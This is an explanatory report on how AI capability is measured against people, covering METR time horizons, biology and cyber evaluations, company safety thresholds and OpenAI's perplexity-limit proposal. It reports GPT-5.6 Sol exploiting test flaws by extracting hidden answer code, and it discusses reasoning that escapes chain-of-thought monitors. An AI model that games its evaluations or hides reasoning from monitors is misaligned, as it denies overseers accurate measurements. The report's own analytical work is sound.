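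Competition can measure ability above the human range wherever fixed rules decide who wins. Besides games, this could include negotiation with a set payoff, or attack and defense on a computer network. But a rating only ranks the competitors. It doesn't show how close any of them is to perfect play, or at what point an ability becomes dangerous. A high rating can also hide a weakness that the usual opponents never exploit, as KataGo's did. And if people choose the winner, as when they vote for the better of two AI answers, the result again depends on what people can recognize.

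### Checks for contradictions

Evaluators can sometimes show that a system is wrong without knowing the right answer, by asking related questions and looking for contradictions. Suppose a system gives a drug a 40% chance of succeeding in its trial and a 45% chance of winning approval, and the drug can't win approval unless the trial succeeds. Approval can't be more likely than trial success, so at least one figure must be off by 2.5 percentage points or more, even though nobody will know for years what happens to the drug.

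Other checks change part of the input that shouldn't affect the answer. A chess engine should evaluate a position the same way if the colors and the side to move are swapped, and a medical system should give the same diagnosis if the symptoms are listed in a different order. These checks work for forecasts, legal judgments, medical advice and other subjects where people can't grade an answer but can say how two answers should relate.

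Passing such consistency checks proves little, because a system that gives every patient the same diagnosis would pass them. The checks put a lower limit on a system's errors, so they can disprove a claim of near-perfect performance, but they can't show that the system outperforms people. They are therefore more useful for deciding whether to rely on a system than for warning that it has become dangerously capable.

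### METR's time horizons

METR's measure keeps people in the comparison but uses the time they take instead of their scores. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve:

chance of success = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that composite scores use, t is how long the task takes a person, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon*, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h is 40 hours and β is 0.6, the agent should succeed at 77% of 10-hour tasks and 23% of 160-hour tasks. The horizon does not measure how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than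 people on the tasks they complete.

The scale has no upper limit because researchers can always add longer tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. It projected that if this trend continued, agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks in another two to four years. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's update of November 20, 2026, only 20 months later, puts recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a work week, with horizons now doubling every 3.6 months. This result covers mainly software and research tasks, a narrower range than METR had forecast.

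At that speed, horizons more than triple between half-yearly tests. Suppose a regulator thinks agents become dangerous when they can do 160-hour tasks, and needs a year to put safeguards in place. A model might pass the horizon that triggers this work just after a test and go undetected for six months, so the regulator has to allow for 18 months of progress, or five doublings. It would have to set the trigger at 160 ÷ 2⁵ = 5 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had already reached that.

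#### Where the tasks run out

The measure needs tasks that the model fails, because otherwise the point of 50% success lies beyond the data. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks in January, including 31 that take people eight hours or more. By METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), few tasks remained that models failed. Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI reports that David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

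Small decisions matter much more near the top. Fixing one mistake in the statistics lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Cheating had a far larger effect in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited flaws in the tests, for instance by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer, and METR detected this more often than with any public model it had tested in the same way. The horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts:

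| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A regulator with an alarm at 50 hours would have had to make the same kind of judgment, because the test could not show whether the model had passed that point.

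The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks, which restores some room to measure stronger models. A separate test, of how long a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning, is also running out of hard tasks. *Think Fast*, by the test's designers, used data up to April 2026 to predict that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that Astra is probably already at 15 to 40 minutes, but the estimate is rough because Astra solves nearly all the test's tasks.

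#### What an hour of human work means

Even well inside the range of the tasks, equal proportional increases in time horizon do not represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

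The human times are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever the assumptions. The horizons themselves were less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the current pace, a shift of that size would change when AI reaches a fixed alarm level by about four months. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the trend too.

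Horizons measured on real work are much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with estimates that extend METR's trend using the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, whereas METR's 50% horizon is about a week. METR has long given reasons to expect such a gap. Its tasks are self-contained, a program can score them, and it compares AI with a newcomer to the project instead of an experienced employee. Naam's comparison is a strong argument against reading a 40-hour horizon as a week of an employee's work, but a weaker one against using it to watch for hacking, where a program can often check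 whether an attempt succeeded.

Longer tasks also need longer human trials. If three people each spend 160 hours on a task at $100 an hour, their time costs $48,000, and 30 such tasks cost about $1.4 million. METR already uses estimates where it has no reliable times. The method also can't score a task that no person can do. Mathematicians have not proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, for example, so there is no human completion time to use. Time horizons can measure how much human work an AI can replace, but not how far it exceeds what people could ever do.

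### Abilities that nobody can grade

Manheim argues that AI may become far better than the best people at many tasks without anyone noticing. Evaluators usually base their tests on human judgment, but as AI approaches the best human level, its disagreement with human judges stops being evidence that it is wrong. Competition can settle such disagreements in chess, and proofs can in mathematics, but many subjects have neither. Developers can still improve their models in those subjects, and if the resulting abilities are dangerous, the danger will grow without anyone measuring it.

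Manheim wrote that people would probably know when AI became superhuman at mathematics, such as when it could prove things that humans cannot, and that is how it turned out. The physics results are more encouraging than his argument suggests. People can often recognize a better answer that they failed to find, and the experts corrected their answer key where it was wrong.

Measurement is harder in medicine. Manheim gives the example of a scan on which AI sees a cancer that no doctor can. Suppose doctors find 10 cancers in 1,000 scans, and an AI flags those 10 and five more. If the doctors' labels are treated as correct, the five extra flags count as false alarms. But if all five extra patients turn out to have cancer a year later, the AI found all 15 cancers and the doctors found only 10. The AI's superior ability can be measured only if someone follows up the patients, which Manheim thinks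 is unlikely.

Treatment is a stronger case for him. If an AI recommends a drug that doctors believe is harmful, they will refuse to prescribe it, so no outcome will show who was right. A randomized trial could settle it, but an ethics board would probably not approve a treatment that every specialist opposes. Trials could start with recommendations that doctors consider odd but harmless, which would test part of the AI's ability.

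The conditions of use can also hide an ability. Manheim considers self-driving cars superhumanly safe because they have fewer accidents than people. But they have to obey the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds.

Some of METR's newest tasks require this kind of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The staff probably did not overlook good designs, since even a player weaker than an engine can see that most of its moves are sensible. On Manheim's view, though, they might have, just as grandmasters misjudged good moves. METR could check by running some of the rejected evaluations and seeing whether they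 predict anything useful. Chandra and colleagues report a similar weakness in physics, where agents asked for new research problems tend to dwell on details that people find uninteresting.

Manheim's conclusion that people won't know when AI becomes superhuman in most domains is too broad for several of the abilities that worry governments most. Researchers can check whether a hacking agent got into a network, and they can measure persuasion by counting how many people change their minds. His argument is much stronger for long-term strategy. Advice on running a company or a war takes years to produce results, which also depend on luck and on what everyone else does. Until then, people can judge the advice only by whether it convinces them, and an AI could become very good at convincing them without giving better advice.

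## Human comparisons in decisions about dangerous capabilities

AI developers already refer to people when they decide how dangerous a model is, but they rarely use percentiles. Their policies contain *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the company says a model needs stronger safeguards. Most of these describe what a person could do with the model's help or whose work the model could take over.

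OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of danger for each kind of risk it tracks. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open up unprecedented ones. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was revising the framework in August 2026, but OpenAI used the same two levels for the models it released that autumn.

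Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force in its current version since July 8, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) since April 17. The table gives examples from all three companies, including two older versions that show how the comparisons have changed:

| Threshold | Comparison with people |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | The model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon |
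| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| OpenAI, High, AI self-improvement | The effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant |
| Google DeepMind, AI research (September 2025 version) | The model could replace any team of Google's AI researchers at a similar cost |
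| Anthropic, AI research (October 2024 version) | The model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely |
| Anthropic, AI research (July 2026 version) | AI plausibly makes models improve twice as fast as they did before it contributed much to research |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyberattacks | None: the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step |

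Some of these comparisons fix the human baseline at a particular date. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools of 2021, and its researchers' output with their output in 2024. Without a fixed date, the baseline would rise every year as people got used to better AI, and a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous one without any single model crossing the threshold.

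Evaluators often test whether a model could help a novice by checking whether its knowledge matches an expert's. They therefore use parity with specialists as evidence, although the table does not list it as a separate threshold.

The consequences of crossing a threshold are also less automatic than they once were. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy tied each capability level to specific safeguards, and the company committed to pause if it couldn't implement them in time. The current policy centers on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, criticizes Google's framework for still relying on internal judgment with little external accountability. A human baseline is therefore one piece of evidence in an argument that the company itself makes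 and judges.

### The virology test and the decisions of 2025

Biology has the longest record of such arguments. In April 2025, Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology. Specialists with web access averaged about 22% on questions from their own areas. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%.

The test's format explains much of why the specialists scored so low in their own field. In the main version, each question has several statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for picking all the true ones and none of the false ones. Suppose a question has five statements. Someone who judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole question right 24% of the time (0.75⁵). Someone who judges each one correctly 85% of the time will score 44% (0.85⁵). The model scored twice as high as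 the specialists, but its lead on each statement may have been closer to ten percentage points.

Anthropic and OpenAI both raised their safeguards for biology within three months of the publication of the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic did so in May, when it released Claude Opus 4. It said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out. In July, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic listed the test among its evaluations of Opus 4, and OpenAI's system cards from that year included virology questions from SecureBio, one of the organizations behind the test.

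Neither company treated outscoring the specialists as proof of danger. Anthropic also had people write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. This test is closer to what the threshold describes because it compares people with and without the model, but it doesn't show whether they could carry out their plans.

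### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people in an actual laboratory. The study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the web and AI models and 76 to use the web alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks, three of which made up the core set. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

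The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The share of people who completed the core set was far lower than anyone had expected:

| | With AI | Web only |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Forecast by biology experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |

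The forecasters thought AI would more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. A company that asked experts instead of using benchmarks would also have overestimated the effect.

However, with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

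To see how much the result should change someone's mind, suppose a regulator had thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds and that it had no effect. A result that isn't significant would occur 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if it did nothing. The probability of a doubling then falls from 50% to:

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%

The group without AI did slightly better in the actual counts, so using those counts instead of just the result "not significant" would lower the figure further, to roughly 30%. That drop matters, but 30% is still too high to dismiss the possibility.

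Other results favored AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was significant among all participants. On one of the core tasks, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all the tasks, they estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

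### Why the two results differ

The gap most likely exists because the two studies measured different things. The virology test compared a model alone with a specialist alone, while the trial compared novices who had a model with novices who didn't, which is the comparison that a threshold about help for novices describes. Different models can't explain the gap, because participants in the trial could use o3, which had scored twice as high as the specialists on the virology test.

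Specialists also wrote the test's questions, and they know which details matter. A novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some of the answers in the trial were wrong, and people with AI requested the correct materials at about the same rate as people without it. On the task where Hong and colleagues could check, participants who used the models more did not do better. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

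The trial suggests that a model can outscore specialists without being dangerous in a novice's hands. A model that scores below specialists could still be dangerous, because a novice who starts from almost nothing could gain a lot from it if it explains things well and catches the novice's mistakes. This supports the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that evaluators should test people and AI together, although in this case testing the AI alone seems to have overstated the danger rather than understated it.

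The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but they had only four hours of training in using AI, could not study at home, and stopped after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. A determined group with better tools might get more help from the same models.

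The models in the trial are also old. The newest, Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025, and participants had it for only the last few days. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the last session. At that speed, a company that waited for a laboratory trial before adding safeguards would already have replaced the tested model by the time it added them.

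This is the best argument for acting before there is proof. It would be weaker if safeguards were very burdensome or hard to reverse, but a company can relax a filter when it has better evidence. The decisions of 2025 still look reasonable because the companies could not rule out serious help to novices, and the trial's upper limit of 2.62 leaves a doubling possible. But the trial counts against using a specialist baseline as the main reason for such a decision.

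### A break-in as the evidence

Evaluators can test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks directly, by letting it attack a simulated network. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest such test that this UK government body has built. The institute deliberately left a weak path in its earlier simulations, but Zero Energy has no planted route and much stronger security. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the test with a security firm, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

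The institute tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful break-ins | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier simulations. The institute said the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

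The threshold describes something a model can do, and the institute watched the models do something close to it, without using a human percentile. Comparing the models with people would have required teams of professional hackers to attack the same network for days, and the result would have shown whether people or models were better at the attack, but not whether the network was safe. The institute's approach also avoids problems that weaken many human baselines, such as underpaid participants and tired specialists.

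The evidence still has gaps. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The threshold also refers to many well-protected systems, while the test covered only one network. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would do that about 5% of the time, so it may not always succeed even on this network.

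A human baseline would help show how much the models add to what attackers can already do, which the test leaves open. If a professional team could break into Zero Energy in an afternoon, the main change would be that more people could afford such an attack. If professionals usually failed, the models would have created a new danger. A government might respond differently in the two cases.

The institute's result also came after the decisions it supports. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. By September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that the model met the threshold. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November and published its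 results on December 1. In this case the early precaution was correct, and waiting for the outside evidence would have delayed it by almost four months.

Biology has no equivalent of Zero Energy, because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to try to make a weapon. Evaluators have to use harmless tasks that require some of the same skills, then judge how far the results apply to making a weapon. Comparisons with novices and specialists will therefore probably remain more important in biology than in cybersecurity.

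### Anthropic's use of the ECI

AI research is another area where evaluators can't safely wait for the outcome, because a company would want to know early if AI began to speed up the development of better AI. Anthropic used its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026.

Anthropic wanted to know whether AI models were improving faster than before, not whether Mythos Preview was better than people. If AI was substantially speeding up research, each new model should improve on the last by more than the earlier trend predicted. The company used public and internal benchmark results to estimate a score for each model, then compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate.

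Anthropic acknowledged several limits to its analysis. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the newest model well, so the most important score was also one of the least certain. The size of the speedup depended on when the analysis assumed it had begun. The trend also does not show what caused the speedup. Anthropic attributed the faster improvement it found in its models to advances by its human researchers, not to help from AI.

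A small error in one score can noticeably change such a comparison. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, and a new model scores 15 points higher than the last one, released six months earlier. The recent pace is 30 points a year, twice the old one. But if the new score could be off by up to 3 points in either direction, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.4. METR's later estimates for Anthropic varied even more, depending on the method.

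This uncertainty matters more now than it did in April. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, describes a change to the company's threshold for automated AI research, which now depends on whether the pace of model improvement has doubled. The 2024 threshold, about replacing an entry-level researcher, was vague but had an obvious human reference point. The new one is easier to express as a number, but a small error in one model's score can move that number above or below two.

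Even a perfectly measured trend would be useful only for this kind of risk. Faster overall progress is a sign that AI may be speeding up research, but it gives almost no information about whether a particular model can help someone make a weapon.

### Two models with the same composite score

Suppose a composite is the average of five tests, and a developer has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards if it scores 50% or more on the virology test. Two models take all five:

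| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 85% | 70% |
| Programming | 85% | 75% |
| General science | 80% | 70% |
| Everyday reasoning | 80% | 65% |
| Virology | 20% | 70% |
| **Average** | **70%** | **70%** |

Only Model B needs the safeguards. This could easily happen if the developer of Model A had removed dangerous virology material from its training data. An alarm set at an average of 70% would go off for both models, falsely for Model A, while an alarm set at 71% would miss Model B. No setting can separate them, because the composite doesn't show which test the points came from.

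Adding more tests makes this worse. In a simple average of 38 benchmarks, the number the original ECI used, raising a model's virology score from 20% to 70% would add only 1.3 points, which could be within the normal variation between runs. A single benchmark among dozens has a similarly small influence on the ECI, although its formula is not a simple average.

Scoring people on the composite wouldn't help either. If specialists averaged 75%, both models would look safely below them, even though Model B might be far better than any of them at virology. A monitoring system needs a separate threshold for each dangerous ability. The composite can still help an evaluator decide which new models to test first.

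### False alarms and missed alarms

A comparison with humans can lead evaluators to flag a harmless model as dangerous or to miss a dangerous one. The harms from these two errors are very different, and they fall on different people.

A false alarm mostly harms the developer and its customers. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. Filters may also block legitimate work, such as a virologist developing a vaccine or a security team looking for a flaw before attackers find it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, observes that developers have to weigh the benefits to defenders when they set cyber thresholds, because the same skills serve both attack and defense. People may also start to ignore alarms if false ones become routine.

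If a comparison with humans fails to flag a dangerous capability, the harm could fall on people who never used the model. This harm may be much larger than the harm from a false alarm, and a company may be unable to undo it.

The difference in costs determines how sure a company should be before it acts. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the loss if it is and nobody acts, s the share of that loss that the safeguard would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguard. Acting is worthwhile when:

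p × s × L > C, or p > C / (s × L)

Suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss of $20 billion. Extra monitoring that costs $100 million and prevents half of the loss is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1%. Canceling the release might cost $2 billion and prevent 90% of the loss, so it would be worthwhile only if that chance is above about 11%. At 5%, the company should monitor the model but still release it. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones with much precision, but they show why one threshold shouldn't trigger every safeguard.

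A significance test is also a poor rule for safety decisions. The test assumes that AI has no effect and limits the chance of a false alarm to about 5%. The novice trial kept to that limit but had a 64% chance of missing a doubling of the odds. A company that added safeguards only after a significant result would be accepting a much higher risk of missing a real effect than of a false alarm, which is a mistake if missing a real effect does more harm.

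Anthropic and OpenAI reversed the burden of proof when they acted because they could not rule out danger. Hardly any test can rule out danger completely, so in time this rule would apply to every capable model and stop distinguishing between them. Developers could prevent this by stating in advance what evidence would be enough. For example, they might require a trial with biology novices to rule out more than a 1.5-fold increase in success. Hong and colleagues reported an upper limit of 2.62, which would not meet that standard, and they point out that experts have not agreed on how large an increase would be meaningful.

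Meeting such a standard would take a much larger trial. The width of the interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of participants, so halving it would take about four times as many people, or around 600. Developers would also have to repeat the trial as models improved.

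## The 2026 proposals to limit how far AI exceeds people

Each threshold in company policies concerns one kind of danger, such as help with making a weapon. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on AI's overall ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that companies should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people.

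Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, the limits would change over time, and a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as human abilities grow. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman want all the leading companies to follow the same rules, so that cautious ones don't fall behind. They say OpenAI's own pause in September hurt its competitive position.

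They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if a company didn't. In a commentary with the same title as the statement, the Canadian education writer Downes (2026) dismisses it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. As it stands, the proposal would not stop anyone from building anything. But OpenAI did suggest a unit for the limits, and it had published its own scores about a week earlier.

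### How loss and perplexity work

The unit is perplexity, which Altman and Brockman call OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". It measures how well a model predicts text after *pretraining*, the stage in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text. Reinforcement learning comes later, when the model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results.

Models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To measure its loss, researchers take text that was not in the training data and look up the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

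loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Suppose a model sees "I" and gives "really" a probability of 25%, then gives "like" 80% and "chocolate" 50%. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities (1.39, 0.22 and 0.69), which is 0.77, and the perplexity is 2.15. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower loss, so a limit on ability would be a minimum permitted loss.

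OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures on November 22. They come from a fixed set of OpenAI's own computer code:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Models when they began producing major mathematical results | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

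The differences add up over a long text because they apply to every token, though they look small for such a large change in what the models could do. A model that predicts text well can compress it by giving short codes to the tokens it assigns high probability. Compressed this way, 1,000 tokens take up about 1,430 bits at a loss of 0.99 and about 1,100 bits at 0.76.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training such a compressor, and that other techniques mainly make use of that intelligence. He therefore wants developers to use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He acknowledges that publishing the figures showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

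Loss has some advantages over benchmarks. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Nobody has to write an answer key, because the correct answer is the next token in the text, and people produce new text every day. A cap on loss would also be harder to evade through efficiency gains than a cap on computing power, such as the one in the Sanders–Casar bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR who prefers perplexity for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

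Safety is another reason to watch pretraining in particular. OpenAI monitors its models largely by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. In September, Pachocki (2026) warned in *An Alien Mind* that this method was becoming less reliable, partly because models with better pretraining are much smarter even when they write out no reasoning. Limiting loss could therefore slow the growth of abilities that models can use without writing out reasoning for a monitor to read.

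### Why passing people at prediction says little

Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI exceeds people, but OpenAI's loss scale has no human baseline. A loss of 0.76 is better than a loss of 0.91, but neither indicates whether a model is better or worse than a human programmer.

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues gave people the same task as language models. One experiment measured how often people correctly guessed the next token after reading part of a text. The other estimated their perplexity. Nobody can assign probabilities to tens of thousands of possible tokens, so people saw the real next token alongside an alternative and judged how likely each was to be the real one. In both experiments, people did consistently worse than even relatively small language models, including a small version of GPT-3.

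By this measure, AI was already superhuman before ChatGPT existed. An alarm set at the human level would have gone off for a model that could not reliably answer simple questions, let alone deceive its operators. People understand what they read far better than that model did, but they have little practice at assigning probabilities to pieces of words. Similarly, a programmer can write excellent code without being able to guess what a colleague will name the next variable.

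The study tested people on ordinary text, so programmers reading OpenAI's code might do somewhat better. But even a perfect measurement of their loss would only show how well they predict code. A limit that required models to stay close to human loss would have banned the small version of GPT-3. A looser limit would need other evidence about what models can do at each level of loss, because the loss itself doesn't show this. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

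### The acceleration in 2026

Two days after OpenAI's figures for 13 models came out, METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and one year at the later rate. The analysis left out an unreleased OpenAI model that was also on the chart.

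Cotra and colleagues call the acceleration very striking, but discuss how to interpret it and what further data would help. All the test text came from OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code, so they may have improved more on this text than on other kinds. Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of test text is small.

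A change in how a model divides text into tokens can also change its loss. Suppose the negative logarithms for a passage add up to 100. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.00, while one that predicts it equally well but splits it into 90 longer tokens has a loss of 1.11. OpenAI switched to a different set of tokens with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. But that switch was in 2024, so it can't explain an acceleration that began in 2026.

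Even if the measurements are right, AI's abilities did not necessarily start growing seven times as fast. The ratio is large partly because loss had barely changed before. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. In that period, OpenAI's models overtook PhDs on GPQA Diamond, mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and a regulator who watched only loss would have missed almost all of this progress.

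### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 and published Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The first is that it misses what models learn afterward. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives the scores, and a commentary by 极客慢生活 (2026), *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives the losses:

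| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A minimum loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

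These comparisons depend on an index that outsiders can't fully check. But the pattern holds regardless of the details of Anthropic's method, because o1 and GPT-4o have nearly the same loss, yet o1 is much better at science questions on any reasonable measure.

#### Making a model look worse

Kaplan also worries that companies could avoid the limit by making their models' loss look worse. According to 凤凰网, he thinks they could do this by changing the training method, at almost no cost and without weakening the model.

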